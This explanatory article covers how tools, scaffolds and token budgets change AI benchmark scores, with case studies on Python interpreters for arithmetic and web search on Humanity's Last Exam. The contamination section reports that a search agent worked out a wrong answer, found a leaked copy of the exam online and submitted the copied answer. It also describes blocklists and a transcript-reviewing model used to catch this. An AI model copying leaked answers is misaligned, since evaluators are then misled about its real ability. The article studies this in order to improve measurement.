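# Measuring what an AI model can do with and without tools and scaffolds

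## Models, tools and scaffolds, and what a capability score measures

A capability score is a measure of what an AI model can do, usually the share of a fixed set of tasks it completes. The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of puzzle games. In 2026 it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The model scored 99.9% when the program around it also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

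### The parts of an AI system

A model is a trained network that turns an input into text or other output. Developers first train it to predict text, which produces the raw pretrained model, and then train it further with reinforcement learning and other methods. OpenAI lists pre-training and reinforcement learning as separate lines of work in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The bare model is the fully trained network answering a prompt without tools or a surrounding program. People who talk about testing "the model alone" nearly always mean the bare model, since developers seldom let outsiders use the raw pretrained version of a leading system.

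A tool is anything outside the model that the model can call to get a result, such as a code interpreter, a search engine or another model. A scaffold is the program around the model that prompts it, runs its tool calls, manages its memory and decides when to stop. Much of the literature calls a scaffold a "harness", which can be confusing because in older machine learning a harness was a suite of tests. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to run it against tasks, from an agent harness, which wraps a model to make it act. For example, Anthropic's documentation for its coding product, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

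Scaffolds vary widely in size. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven, mostly coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python with a single tool, the command line. Claude Code has 43 tools and a permission system, and it can start other agents.

A budget is the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time, money or number of attempts that a model is allowed on a task. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, larger budgets or extra training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's score and the higher score that better elicitation would have produced. An evaluator can't determine this gap from a single result, because the higher score would come from a test that hasn't been run yet.

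### The agent loop

A bare model can only write requests to run a program or open a web page, and a scaffold carries them out. The basic cycle goes back to ReAct, a 2022 method that interleaved a model's reasoning with actions. Suppose the question is how many days Albert Einstein lived, and the scaffold offers one tool, a Python interpreter.

1. The scaffold assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will receive on this call: general instructions, a description of the interpreter and the question.
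2. The model outputs a tool call. In this case it is a line of Python that subtracts 14 March 1879 from 18 April 1955, in a format that marks it as code to run.
3. The scaffold parses the output, checks that its rules permit the call, and runs the code.
4. The interpreter returns 27,793, and the scaffold adds that result to the context.
5. The scaffold calls the model again with the longer context. The model can now output a final answer or another tool call, for instance if the code had failed.
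6. The loop stops when the model submits an answer, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time.

In the third step, the scaffold has to validate the proposed action and carry it out, and may reject or repair it, as Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*. The same output from the same model can therefore solve the task under one scaffold and produce a formatting error under another.

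Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe the loop in symbols. Let *s*ₜ be everything the system has stored at step *t*. At each step, the scaffold selects a context *c*(*s*ₜ) from *s*ₜ. The model, with weights θ, produces an action *a*ₜ drawn from a probability distribution π_θ(· | *c*(*s*ₜ)). The environment returns an observation *o*ₜ, and the scaffold computes the next state *s*ₜ₊₁ from *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ and *o*ₜ. The model's only input is *c*(*s*ₜ), and it retains nothing from earlier calls unless the scaffold includes it in that context.

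Zhang and colleagues conclude that coherence over a long task is a property of the scaffold, not the model. That seems too strong, because many scaffolds have the model write its own notes or summaries, and the quality of the memory then depends on both the model and the scaffold.

### A score as a function of four things

It helps to write a score as

S(model, scaffold, budget, task set)

where the scaffold includes whatever tools it offers, and the task set includes the rule for marking answers. Zhang and colleagues use a shorter form, B(M, H), for the score of a model M under a harness H. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, ask evaluators to report results for the pair under a stated task environment, budget and protocol, which comes to much the same list. The idea is older than language models. Russell and Subramanian (1995),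 in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, described an agent as a program running on an architecture that executes only a finite number of instructions per time step, so that a limit on computation was part of the agent's definition.

A published score is for particular values of all four arguments, even when only the model is named, because nobody can run a test without choosing a prompt, a stopping rule, a limit and some tasks. OpenAI's announcement names the model and the test when it gives GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%. The run also used a particular scaffold and, by ARC Prize's account, cost $18,817. A test of the bare model has an almost empty scaffold, but someone still wrote the prompt and set the maximum length of the answer.

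The token budget alone can change a score a lot. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models through one shared scaffold with token limits far above the usual ones. Raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical conversations, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points. If a score is reported without its budget, the reader cannot tell whether it is close to what the model could reach with more tokens or well below it. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, makes the stronger claim that a result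 on the hacking test Cybench without a stated budget measures the budget as much as the model.

The same experiment shows how many small choices the other arguments involve. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the runs the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right. The larger budget raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points with that feedback and by 8.3 points without it. They warn that their absolute scores are not comparable with published ones because they used at most 100 tasks from each of the five main benchmarks, and only 12 from FrontierMath.

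A scaffold can hide differences between models as well as raise their scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares a setting in which the scaffold performs every critical step with one in which the model has to do everything itself. Models tie in the first setting and spread out in the second. An agent leaderboard is therefore good evidence about the pairs of model and scaffold on it, but much weaker evidence about the models themselves. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a Stanford analysis of 22 benchmarks, estimates how dependable rankings are on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rankings of fixed pairs reach 0.935 to 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models reach only 0.148 to 0.841. Where reliability is low because too few scaffolds were tested, adding any number of similar tasks would raise it by at most 0.097.

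### Three ways to state uplift

Uplift is the rise in a model's measured performance when an evaluator adds a tool or scaffold and keeps the model, budget and task set fixed. Let *p* be the score before the change and *q* the score after it, both as fractions.

The simplest measure is the gain in percentage points, *q* − *p*. Another is the share of errors removed, (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), which divides the gain by the largest gain possible. A third is the odds ratio, [*q*/(1 − *q*)] / [*p*/(1 − *p*)], where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

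| Change in score | Percentage points | Share of errors removed | Odds before and after | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 20 | 20/50 = 40% | 1.00 and 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 90% to 97% | 7 | 7/10 = 70% | 9.00 and 32.33 | 3.59 |

The rise from 50% to 70% is almost three times as large in points, but the rise from 90% to 97% is larger on both of the other measures. Points are the right measure for someone who wants to know how many more tasks will get done, while someone who has to check the output for failures cares that they fell from ten in a hundred to three. Measures based on errors are more sensitive to chance near the top of the scale, though. On a test of 100 tasks, the second gain is only seven tasks, and two lucky successes would change the share of errors removed by 20 percentage points.

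The case for odds comes from the theory of examinations. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, model the chance that model *m* in scaffold *s* solves task *j* as

P = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ)

where θₘ is the ability of the model, θₛ that of the scaffold, βⱼ the difficulty of the task, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Under this formula the logarithm of the odds is simply θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ. A better scaffold that raises θₛ by an amount Δ therefore multiplies the odds by e^Δ on every task and for every model, whatever the starting score. If the formula holds, the ratio of odds is the one measure of the three that describes the scaffold and not the starting point. Ge and colleagues found that it predicted results usefully for pairings left out of the data, so long as the model and the scaffold each appeared there in other pairings.

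The formula has no term for a scaffold that suits one model better than another, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such effects are large. The constant odds ratio also holds for each task, not for a benchmark's average. If half the tasks in a test have a 10% chance of success and half have a 90% chance, tripling the odds on each task raises those chances to 25% and 96.4%. The average rises from 50% to 60.7%, so the odds ratio computed from the averages is 1.55, not 3.

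### Where the agent ends

An evaluator who adds a Python interpreter has to decide whether it is part of the system being tested or part of that system's surroundings. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act for reward, has long faced the same problem. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from the field's standard textbook, puts the boundary at the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge, and allows it to sit in different places for different purposes. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, showed that moving a processing step between the agent and the environment changes the value function, which gives the expected reward from each situation. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point to agency itself. They borrow an example from Niels Bohr, in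 which a person and a stick may count as one system or as a person holding an object, depending on the activity.

For language models, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) proposes using control and coupling to separate an agent from its environment. The live Wikipedia is part of the environment because strangers may edit it, while an offline copy that only the agent can write to is part of the agent's memory. Running code counts as internal reasoning if it happens in the agent's own virtual environment and as external action if it happens on an external machine. This rule is sensible but still a convention, and the paper allows practitioners to choose another framing if it is consistent and useful. Gertler and colleagues group the model and harness together and exclude the target environment, such as the codebase that an agent is modifying. They concede that the line between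 model and harness is not always sharp either, because developers now train models with particular harnesses.

The choice of boundary changes what a score describes but not the score itself. Suppose a model gets 60% of a set of sums right unaided and 90% with an interpreter. If the interpreter is inside the boundary, the system being measured gets 90% of the sums right. If it is outside, the model can do 60% of the sums itself and gets 90% right by writing programs when something is available to run them. Both descriptions are true, but a comparison that switches between them can mislead. ARC Prize avoids this when it reports runs in which GPT-6 Astra could execute its own code. Its human participants had no interpreter or scratch pad, so it treats the results of those runs as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

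### What a threshold could refer to

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law or policy requires added safeguards, a pause or a report. Once a score has four arguments, "the model's ability" could mean the ability of at least three different objects:

- **The bare model**, with score S(model, no scaffold, budget, task set).
- **The system as deployed**, with the scaffold, tools and limits that users actually get.
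- **The best system anyone could build around the model**, which is the maximum of S over all scaffolds and all budgets that someone could afford.

The bare model is the easiest of these to hold constant from one test to the next, but people seldom use it on its own. Zhang and colleagues say an agent's score is well defined only when read as a property of the whole agent, by which they mean the deployed system. However, one model may be used in many products, and each product can change while the model's weights stay the same.

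Nobody can measure the best possible system directly, so any test gives only a lower bound on its performance. McFadyen and colleagues say this of their own methods, which are deliberately simple. In their hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when the tokens ran out. The bound also depends on the resources of whoever is using the model. McFadyen and colleagues take results at large budgets as evidence of what well-resourced actors could achieve, and results at small budgets as evidence about misuse by people with fewer resources. The maximum can rise after release if someone writes a better scaffold, even though the weights have not changed.

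Suppose a policy sets a threshold of 50% on a security test. A model scores 20% on its own, 45% in the developer's product, and 60% in a scaffold that an outside team publishes three months later. Whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on which of these three setups the policy specifies.

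## Word problems in arithmetic: adding a Python interpreter

The first clean measurement of uplift from a tool used school arithmetic problems. In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write a short Python program for each word problem and ran it in an interpreter. They compared the results with the same model's answers when it reasoned in ordinary text.

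Their main test was GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems written by people. In a typical problem, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the solver must work out how much she has left. In *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, Plaat, Wong and colleagues (2024) call GSM8K the benchmark most often associated with reasoning by language models.

Gao and colleagues prompted Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, in three ways. Each prompt began with a few solved examples. In the "direct" prompts, each example gave only a question and its answer. The "chain of thought" prompts also included the reasoning in text. In the PAL prompts, each solution was a program that left the answer for the interpreter to compute. The chain-of-thought and PAL prompts used the same example questions, so the choice of examples can't explain a difference in their results.

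### One problem worked both ways

In one question, a bag marked $140 has a 5% discount, and the task is to find the price paid. Codex correctly reasoned in text that the buyer pays 95% of the price and that 95% of 140 is 133. Gao and colleagues then changed the marked price to $3,921,772.0722. Codex wrote the same reasoning but answered $3,730,654.0682, which is almost $5,000 more than the correct $3,725,683.47.

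A PAL-style solution to the second version would look like this:

```python
marked_price = 3921772.0722
discount = 0.05
answer = marked_price * (1 - discount)
```

The model stops after the third line, which contains no result. The interpreter does the multiplication and returns 3725683.46859. In the text version, the plan is just as good, but the model also has to write out the digits of the product piece by piece, as it writes words. It gets the first two digits right and goes wrong at the third.

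However, an interpreter can't correct a mistake in the model's plan. In another question, contact lenses come 90 to a box, with 10% off the price, and the task is to find the cost of each pair if Pete buys two boxes. With a box price of $5,451,440, Codex subtracted the discount correctly and got $4,906,296. It then divided the price of one box by the 180 lenses in two boxes, and got $2,725,849 instead of about $27,257. Python would have fixed the division, but the answer would still have been wrong, because a pair costs about $109,029.

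### Scores with and without the interpreter

About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so the test requires little difficult arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore built GSM-Hard, which uses the same questions but replaces one number in each with a random number of up to seven digits.

| Set-up | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, answer only | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Codex, reasoning in text | 65.6% | 23.1% |
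| Codex, program run by an interpreter | 72.0% | 61.2% |
| PaLM-540B, reasoning in text | 56.9% | not reported |

On GSM8K, the interpreter added 6.4 percentage points, removed 19% of the errors and multiplied the odds of success by 1.35. On GSM-Hard, it added 38.1 points, removed 50% of the errors and multiplied the odds by 5.25. Only the size of the numbers in the problems differed between the two tests; the model and the tool were the same. The uplift from an interpreter therefore depends on the tasks as well as the tool. A formula that gives each scaffold one fixed ability, like that of Ge and colleagues, has no term for a tool that helps much more with some tasks than with others.

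Large numbers might also have disrupted the model's reasoning. To check, Gao and colleagues compared Codex's text solutions to 25 questions in both versions and judged the reasoning nearly identical in 16. That count is slightly too high, since it includes the contact-lens question, where Codex ignored the discount in the original version but applied it in the large-number version. Still, arithmetic looks like the main cause. Putting large numbers into the worked examples barely helped, raising the text score from 23.3% to 23.8%.

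GSM-Hard's creators produced most of its reference answers by rerunning PAL's programs with the new numbers. This may favour PAL a little, although they checked 25 of the programs by hand and found them all correct. Some of the altered questions make no sense. One describes a bumper-car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and asks how many are yellow.

Financial reports provide better evidence that large numbers matter, because such numbers occur in them naturally. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested Codex on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports whose figures often run into the millions. Codex scored 40.4% when it worked out the answers in text and 64.5% when it wrote programs to calculate them, even though the researchers marked the text answers more leniently, allowing an error of 0.1%.

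Gao and colleagues stress that Codex with an interpreter beat PaLM-540B by 15 points on GSM8K, but the interpreter added only 6.4 of those points. Codex was already 8.7 points ahead when it reasoned in text. PaLM was a Google model with 540 billion parameters, about three times the 175 billion that Chen and colleagues list for Codex. SVAMP, a simpler set of word problems, gives a fairer example of a tool making up for this difference in size. Codex scored 74.8% on SVAMP in text, below PaLM's 79.0%, and roughly matched PaLM with the interpreter, at 79.4%.

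Sampling more solutions can also make up for the lack of an interpreter. When Codex wrote 40 text solutions to each GSM8K question and the most common answer was taken as final, it scored 78.0%, more than it did with a single program. With 40 programs per question it scored 80.4%, so the interpreter's advantage shrank to 2.4 points. Voting works because arithmetic mistakes tend to give different wrong numbers, while correct solutions all agree. But it takes much more compute to get the arithmetic right this way, and an evaluator who reported only the 40-sample scores would conclude that the interpreter hardly mattered.

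### When the model has to run its own program

With PAL, the model writes code instead of prose, and an interpreter runs the code. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gao and colleagues kept the code and removed the interpreter. They added the final answer to each example program in the prompt, so that Codex would write a program and then state what the program would return. Codex scored 23.2% on GSM8K this way, compared with 72.0% with the interpreter and 19.7% when it gave answers with no working.

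The model writes the program in both conditions, so the 48.8-point difference between them measures the effect of executing it. Writing the solution as code had almost no effect by itself.

However, the experiment understates how well Codex could execute programs, because the model had to give the answer straight after writing the program, with nowhere to write the intermediate values. When it reasoned in text, it worked out each value as it went along and scored 65.6%. The interpreter therefore added 48.8 points over a model that could not write out intermediate values and 6.4 points over one that could. Both figures are correct, so anyone who quotes an uplift needs to state the baseline.

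Two further experiments kept the interpreter but changed how the program was written. When Codex had to compress each solution into a single expression, its score fell to 47.8%. Replacing meaningful variable names with single letters lowered the score from 71.8% to 59.0%. Variable names don't affect how Python runs a program, so the second drop must come from the model, which evidently uses the names to reason through the problem as it writes the program.

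Models have since become much better at predicting what a program will do. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models programs in a small C-like language and asked them for the final value of every variable. Two of the strongest were GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

| Programs | Median length | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
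|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted by people from coding problems | 19 lines | 100% | 93% |
| Translated by a model from competition code | 106 lines | 94% | 91% |
| Generated by a fuzzer, a tool that writes random programs | 794 lines | 57% | 73% |

A good 2025 model could therefore execute programs as short as the ones in PAL without an interpreter. Older models could execute some of them if they reasoned first. GPT-4o-mini got 31% of the shortest programs right when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first, which is roughly what one would expect from the two Codex baselines.

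Models still had trouble with longer programs. When Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked for a full trace, meaning every step of the run and the formal rule behind it, the best score was 35%, on the shortest programs. This is a severe test, because a single wrong step fails the whole answer. In another condition, they swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that a plus sign meant subtraction. With the more detailed of two notations for the rules, the score of the open-weight model QwQ 32B fell from 98% to 7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 98%. QwQ was apparently predicting what such programs usually do instead of following the rules it was given, as an interpreter would.

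### From prompted tools to trained ones

Chen and colleagues published Program of Thoughts in the same month as PAL, with much the same method. Their results also show that the form of the tool matters. Codex scored 63.1% on GSM8K when it reasoned in text. Adding a calculator to correct the equations in the finished text raised the score to 65.4%, while having the model write programs instead raised it to 71.6%. The calculator helped less because it could correct only the equations it could extract from the text.

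In both of these methods, the prompts told the model to use the tool on every question. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide for itself when to use a tool. They prompted GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text, and then ran the calls. For each call, they measured the model's error in predicting the words that followed, both with the call and its result (*L*⁺) and without the result (*L*⁻). They kept the call only if *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ exceeded a threshold, and trained the model on the resulting text.

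Schick and colleagues then tested the same trained model with the calls off and on. With a calculator that only added, subtracted, multiplied and divided, its score rose from 14.8% to 40.4% on the word problems of ASDiv, from 6.3% to 29.4% on SVAMP and from 15.0% to 44.0% on MAWPS. GPT-3, about 25 times larger and without tools, scored 14.0%, 10.0% and 19.8%. The training also helped when the calls were off, raising GPT-J's ASDiv score from 7.5% to 14.8%. Testing a tool-trained model without its tools therefore doesn't show how the model performed before the training.

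Neither approach helped models that were too weak to use the tool. In the Toolformer experiments, models with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained almost nothing from the calculator. Gao and colleagues found that writing programs instead of reasoning in text lowered the GSM8K score of text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model that was poor at code, from 26.5% to 8.6%. It raised the score of its successor, text-davinci-002, from 46.9% to 65.8%, and that of text-davinci-003 from 65.3% to 69.8%. The gain was largest for text-davinci-002, which could write decent programs but still made many mistakes in text.

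An interpreter still helped as models improved. Chen and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 92.0% on GSM8K in text and 97.2% with programs. The gain was only 5.2 points, but it removed 65% of the remaining errors, compared with 23% for Codex in their tests. GPT-4 made few planning mistakes on problems this easy, so an interpreter could prevent a larger share of its errors. On FinQA, GPT-4 still gained 15.8 points.

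### Competition and research mathematics since 2025

GSM8K is now too easy to separate leading models, so developers have moved on to competitions such as the AIME, an American examination for strong secondary-school students. Wizwand's *Mathematics on AIME Art of Problem Solving 2025 2026 (Score)*, a page that collects published results, lists GPT-5 at 94.6% without tools and 99.6% with Python. Python removed 93% of the errors, but the practical gain is small, because five percentage points is less than one question on a 15-question AIME paper.

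The comparison is difficult to make for harder problems because the interpreter has become part of the standard test. Epoch AI, a research group, gives every model a Python tool on the FrontierMath benchmark and includes instructions for calling it in the prompt. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the benchmark's hardest tier, up from 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives no figures for either model without Python, so the results don't show how much of either score depends on running code.

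A scaffold can still help with research problems, though the evidence comes from a scaffold that is more than an interpreter. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, gave ten of them to GPT-6 Astra in October. Queried directly, the model solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold built on the same model by an academic team, solved nine for $1,888. The scaffold used far more computation, so the two extra solutions can't be attributed to its tools, and with only ten problems the difference could partly be luck.

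An interpreter probably helps current models less than it helped Codex, at least on problems with short calculations. There is more reason to use one when the calculation is long, as with the 794-line programs. Current models may well predict the output of those programs better than GPT-5-mini did, but a computer can run them in a fraction of a second and give the exact result.

### The calculator objection

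xAI published competition results for its model Grok 4, some of them with Python. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* objected that two of the competitions, the AIME and the HMMT (a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT), should not have had a Python setting, because contestants take both by hand. The more general objection is that a calculator is always accurate, so its accuracy is not evidence of the model's ability. GSM-Hard gives this some support, since most of the 38 points that Codex gained there came from multiplications and divisions that it could not do reliably on its own.

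A model with a Python interpreter still has to choose the right computation. One way to test how much that choice matters is to keep the interpreter fixed and change the model. Chen and colleagues did this on GSM8K. CodeGen, a 16-billion-parameter open model, scored 8.2%, Codex scored 71.6%, and GPT-4 scored 97.2%. Python was equally accurate for all three, so the differences must come from the programs they wrote.

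Chen and colleagues examined 198 questions about financial tables that Codex got wrong with an interpreter. In 47% of them the program used the wrong values, in 33% the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. The other 5% turned out to be correct. A tool can also return a correct but irrelevant result. When the model was generating Toolformer's training data, it reached a sentence about "85 patients (23%)" and used the calculator to divide 85 by 23. This gave 3.70, which has no bearing on the sentence.

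The reply holds for word problems, which mainly test whether the model can choose the right computation. It gets weaker as the tool does more. Program of Thoughts let models call SymPy, a Python library that solves equations, and some of its largest gains were on questions involving linear and polynomial equations. On these questions, the model sets up the equation and the library does the algebra, which a school examiner would normally want to see. The AIME is a more extreme case, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a program can sometimes find it by trying all the possibilities, without the insight the question was designed to test.

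Epoch AI is therefore right that an AIME score with Python shouldn't be compared with a human contestant's. The score is still meaningful, though it's harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the model and how much to Python. Python is free, and anyone who can run the model can give it an interpreter, so when a task involves heavy calculation, a score without one understates what people could do with the model.

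## Expert exam questions: adding web search

A search engine can supply facts that the model never learned, and sometimes the answer itself, whereas a Python interpreter carries out a calculation that the model has written down. Humanity's Last Exam is the most convenient test for measuring how much search adds, because developers publish scores on it with and without tools.

### An exam meant to resist lookup

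By early 2025 the leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic subjects, so it was little use for comparing them. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set out to replace such tests with much harder questions whose short answers a computer could still mark. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. The organisers offered co-authorship of the paper and $500,000 in prizes.

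The organisers first tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees assessed these in two rounds, and 2,500 made it into the public exam. About 14% of those include an image. The organisers also kept a private set of questions to check whether models were doing well on the public ones only because they had seen them before.

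The first scores were low, at 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 8.0% for its o1, partly because the exam was designed to include only questions that models of that period had failed.

The rules also required questions to be "non-searchable", so that simple retrieval would not be enough. One published example asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A model without tools can answer only if it learned this fact in training or can work it out from related facts.

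### What search changes

With search, the scaffold lets the model send queries and open web pages. For the hummingbird question, the model first has to work out what to look for, probably a paper on the tail muscles of birds. The search engine returns links with short extracts, and the model chooses which to open. It then has to check that the page describes the right bone in the right group of birds. If one paper describes the bone and another the muscles around it, the model has to combine the two before it can count the tendons.

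With web search, the model needs less knowledge of the answer, but it still needs enough knowledge of the subject to write a sensible query and identify a relevant page. The exam therefore also tests research skill.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured the effect of web search on Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model trained to do online research. On 149 medical and biological questions from the exam, the general-purpose model Tongyi was built from got 19 right. Tongyi got 23 right with search turned off and 37 with it on. The extra training alone thus added four correct answers and search added another 14, although the training presumably also taught the model to search well.

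### Paired scores from 2025 and 2026

The table gives four pairs of scores. Wang and colleagues quote the pair for Grok 4, from xAI. The pair for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a web digest of Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's tests). The last two pairs are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June.

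| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

The gain in points fell by more than half between Grok 4 and Fable 5. The share of errors removed fell much less, so most of the apparent decline arises because Fable 5 had fewer errors left to remove. The comparison is rough because Grok 4 comes from a different developer with different tools.

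Among Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 scored 2.2 points higher than Mythos Preview without tools but 0.2 points (about five questions) lower with them. Tools therefore added less to the newer model's score, perhaps because it already knew some things that the older one had to look up. However, Opus 4.8 scored seven points lower than Mythos Preview without tools and gained almost exactly as much from them, so a model that knows less does not always gain more.

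In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, 9.7 points above Fable 5 with tools. The uplift from tools can't be calculated without Fable 5.2's score without them. Subtracting Fable 5's score without tools, 59.0%, would give 15.2 points, but that difference combines the effect of tools with the effect of two model updates.

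### What "with tools" covers

Developers may be adding different things under the same label. Wang and colleagues describe Grok 4's higher score only as web-enabled. For Mythos Preview, the digest lists web search, a tool for fetching pages, code execution and the ability to call tools from inside the model's programs. The scaffold also condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens and let the model use up to 3 million tokens in total.

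Mythos Preview's 7.9-point gain therefore can't all be attributed to search. Running code helps with calculation-heavy questions, and a larger budget can help by itself, as it did on this exam when the UK AI Security Institute experimented with token limits. To isolate the effect of search, a developer would have to keep the code interpreter and the budget fixed and turn off only web access, as Wang and colleagues did with Tongyi.

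Even for the same product, reported scores can differ. Wang and colleagues give Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, a score of 44.4% with web search, while *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) gives it 50.7%, also with web search. The second figure may be higher because it leaves out the questions with images, as Phan and colleagues did for models that couldn't read them.

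Safeguards can also affect scores. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53% in independent tests. The refusals probably explain some of the shortfall from Anthropic's figures, and they aren't evidence of whether the model knew the answers.

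### When the agent finds the exam

An agent searching the web may find the exam itself. Han and colleagues at Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, call this search-time contamination. Unlike ordinary contamination, in which a model sees test questions during training, it can occur even if the model had never seen the question before searching.

Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They looked for leaks mainly on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The site's official copy of the exam requires permission to access, but other users had uploaded open copies with the answers. The team logged every source the agents retrieved and flagged a question if a web address pointed to one of these copies.

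The agents reached a copy for 3.36% to 3.44% of the questions (84 out of 2,500 for Sonar Pro). In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer, compared it with the answer in the copy, and submitted the copied one. The agents generally did better on the contaminated questions than on the rest, by over 10% for Sonar Pro and 20% for Sonar Deep Research.

To check whether those questions were just easier, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, though they don't specify whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the earlier score. Even a 15-point drop on 3.4% of the exam would lower the overall score by only about half a point. Turning search off altogether had a far larger effect, cutting Sonar Deep Research's score on the exam to roughly a third.

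Answers can also appear on sites other than Hugging Face, so another test limited the agents to pages dated before the exam's release. Their scores were lower than with unrestricted search, especially for Sonar Deep Research, so later pages had been helping. Those pages may have included leaked answers, legitimate new research, or both. But the scores were still well above those without search. Pages older than the exam can't be copies of it, so this is good evidence that much of the uplift was real. It is not conclusive, because Perplexity's filter relies on the date recorded for each page and can let undated pages through.

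The 3% rate is also specific to certain agents in mid-2025. Han and colleagues tested agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic too, but these almost never retrieved a link to Hugging Face, possibly because their tools could not read its dataset pages.

Wang and colleagues separated three kinds of contamination: links towards a benchmark, pages with the question's text or context but not the answer, and pages with both the question and the answer. On their 149 exam questions, Tongyi found explicit answers to three and got all three right. Leaked answers could therefore account for at most three of the 14 correct answers that search added, or two percentage points of accuracy, unless the detector missed some.

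Their headline figure is higher, at up to 4%. It seems to come from comparing Tongyi's overall score of 24.8% with its 20.8% on questions where no suspicious link appeared. That comparison assumes the two groups of questions are equally hard. Their other results cast doubt on this, because on two of the six medical tests they used, Tongyi did worse on the questions with such links.

Contamination can be common without inflating a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research was tested on 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on American medical licensing exams. For 60 of them, it visited pages that contained both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without it.

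### Blocklists and transcript reviews

When testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked both the search tool and the page-fetching tool from accessing known sources that discuss the exam. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read every transcript and flagged any in which the agent seemed to have retrieved an answer from such a source. Anthropic re-marked the confirmed cases as wrong.

A blocklist can contain only the sources its compilers know about, and leaked questions can turn up on ordinary websites. Anthropic printed its list for the exam in the June system card, and a reader in a forum thread about the card noticed that the list included a link to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Wang and colleagues add that matching web addresses can also catch pages that are about a benchmark but contain no answers.

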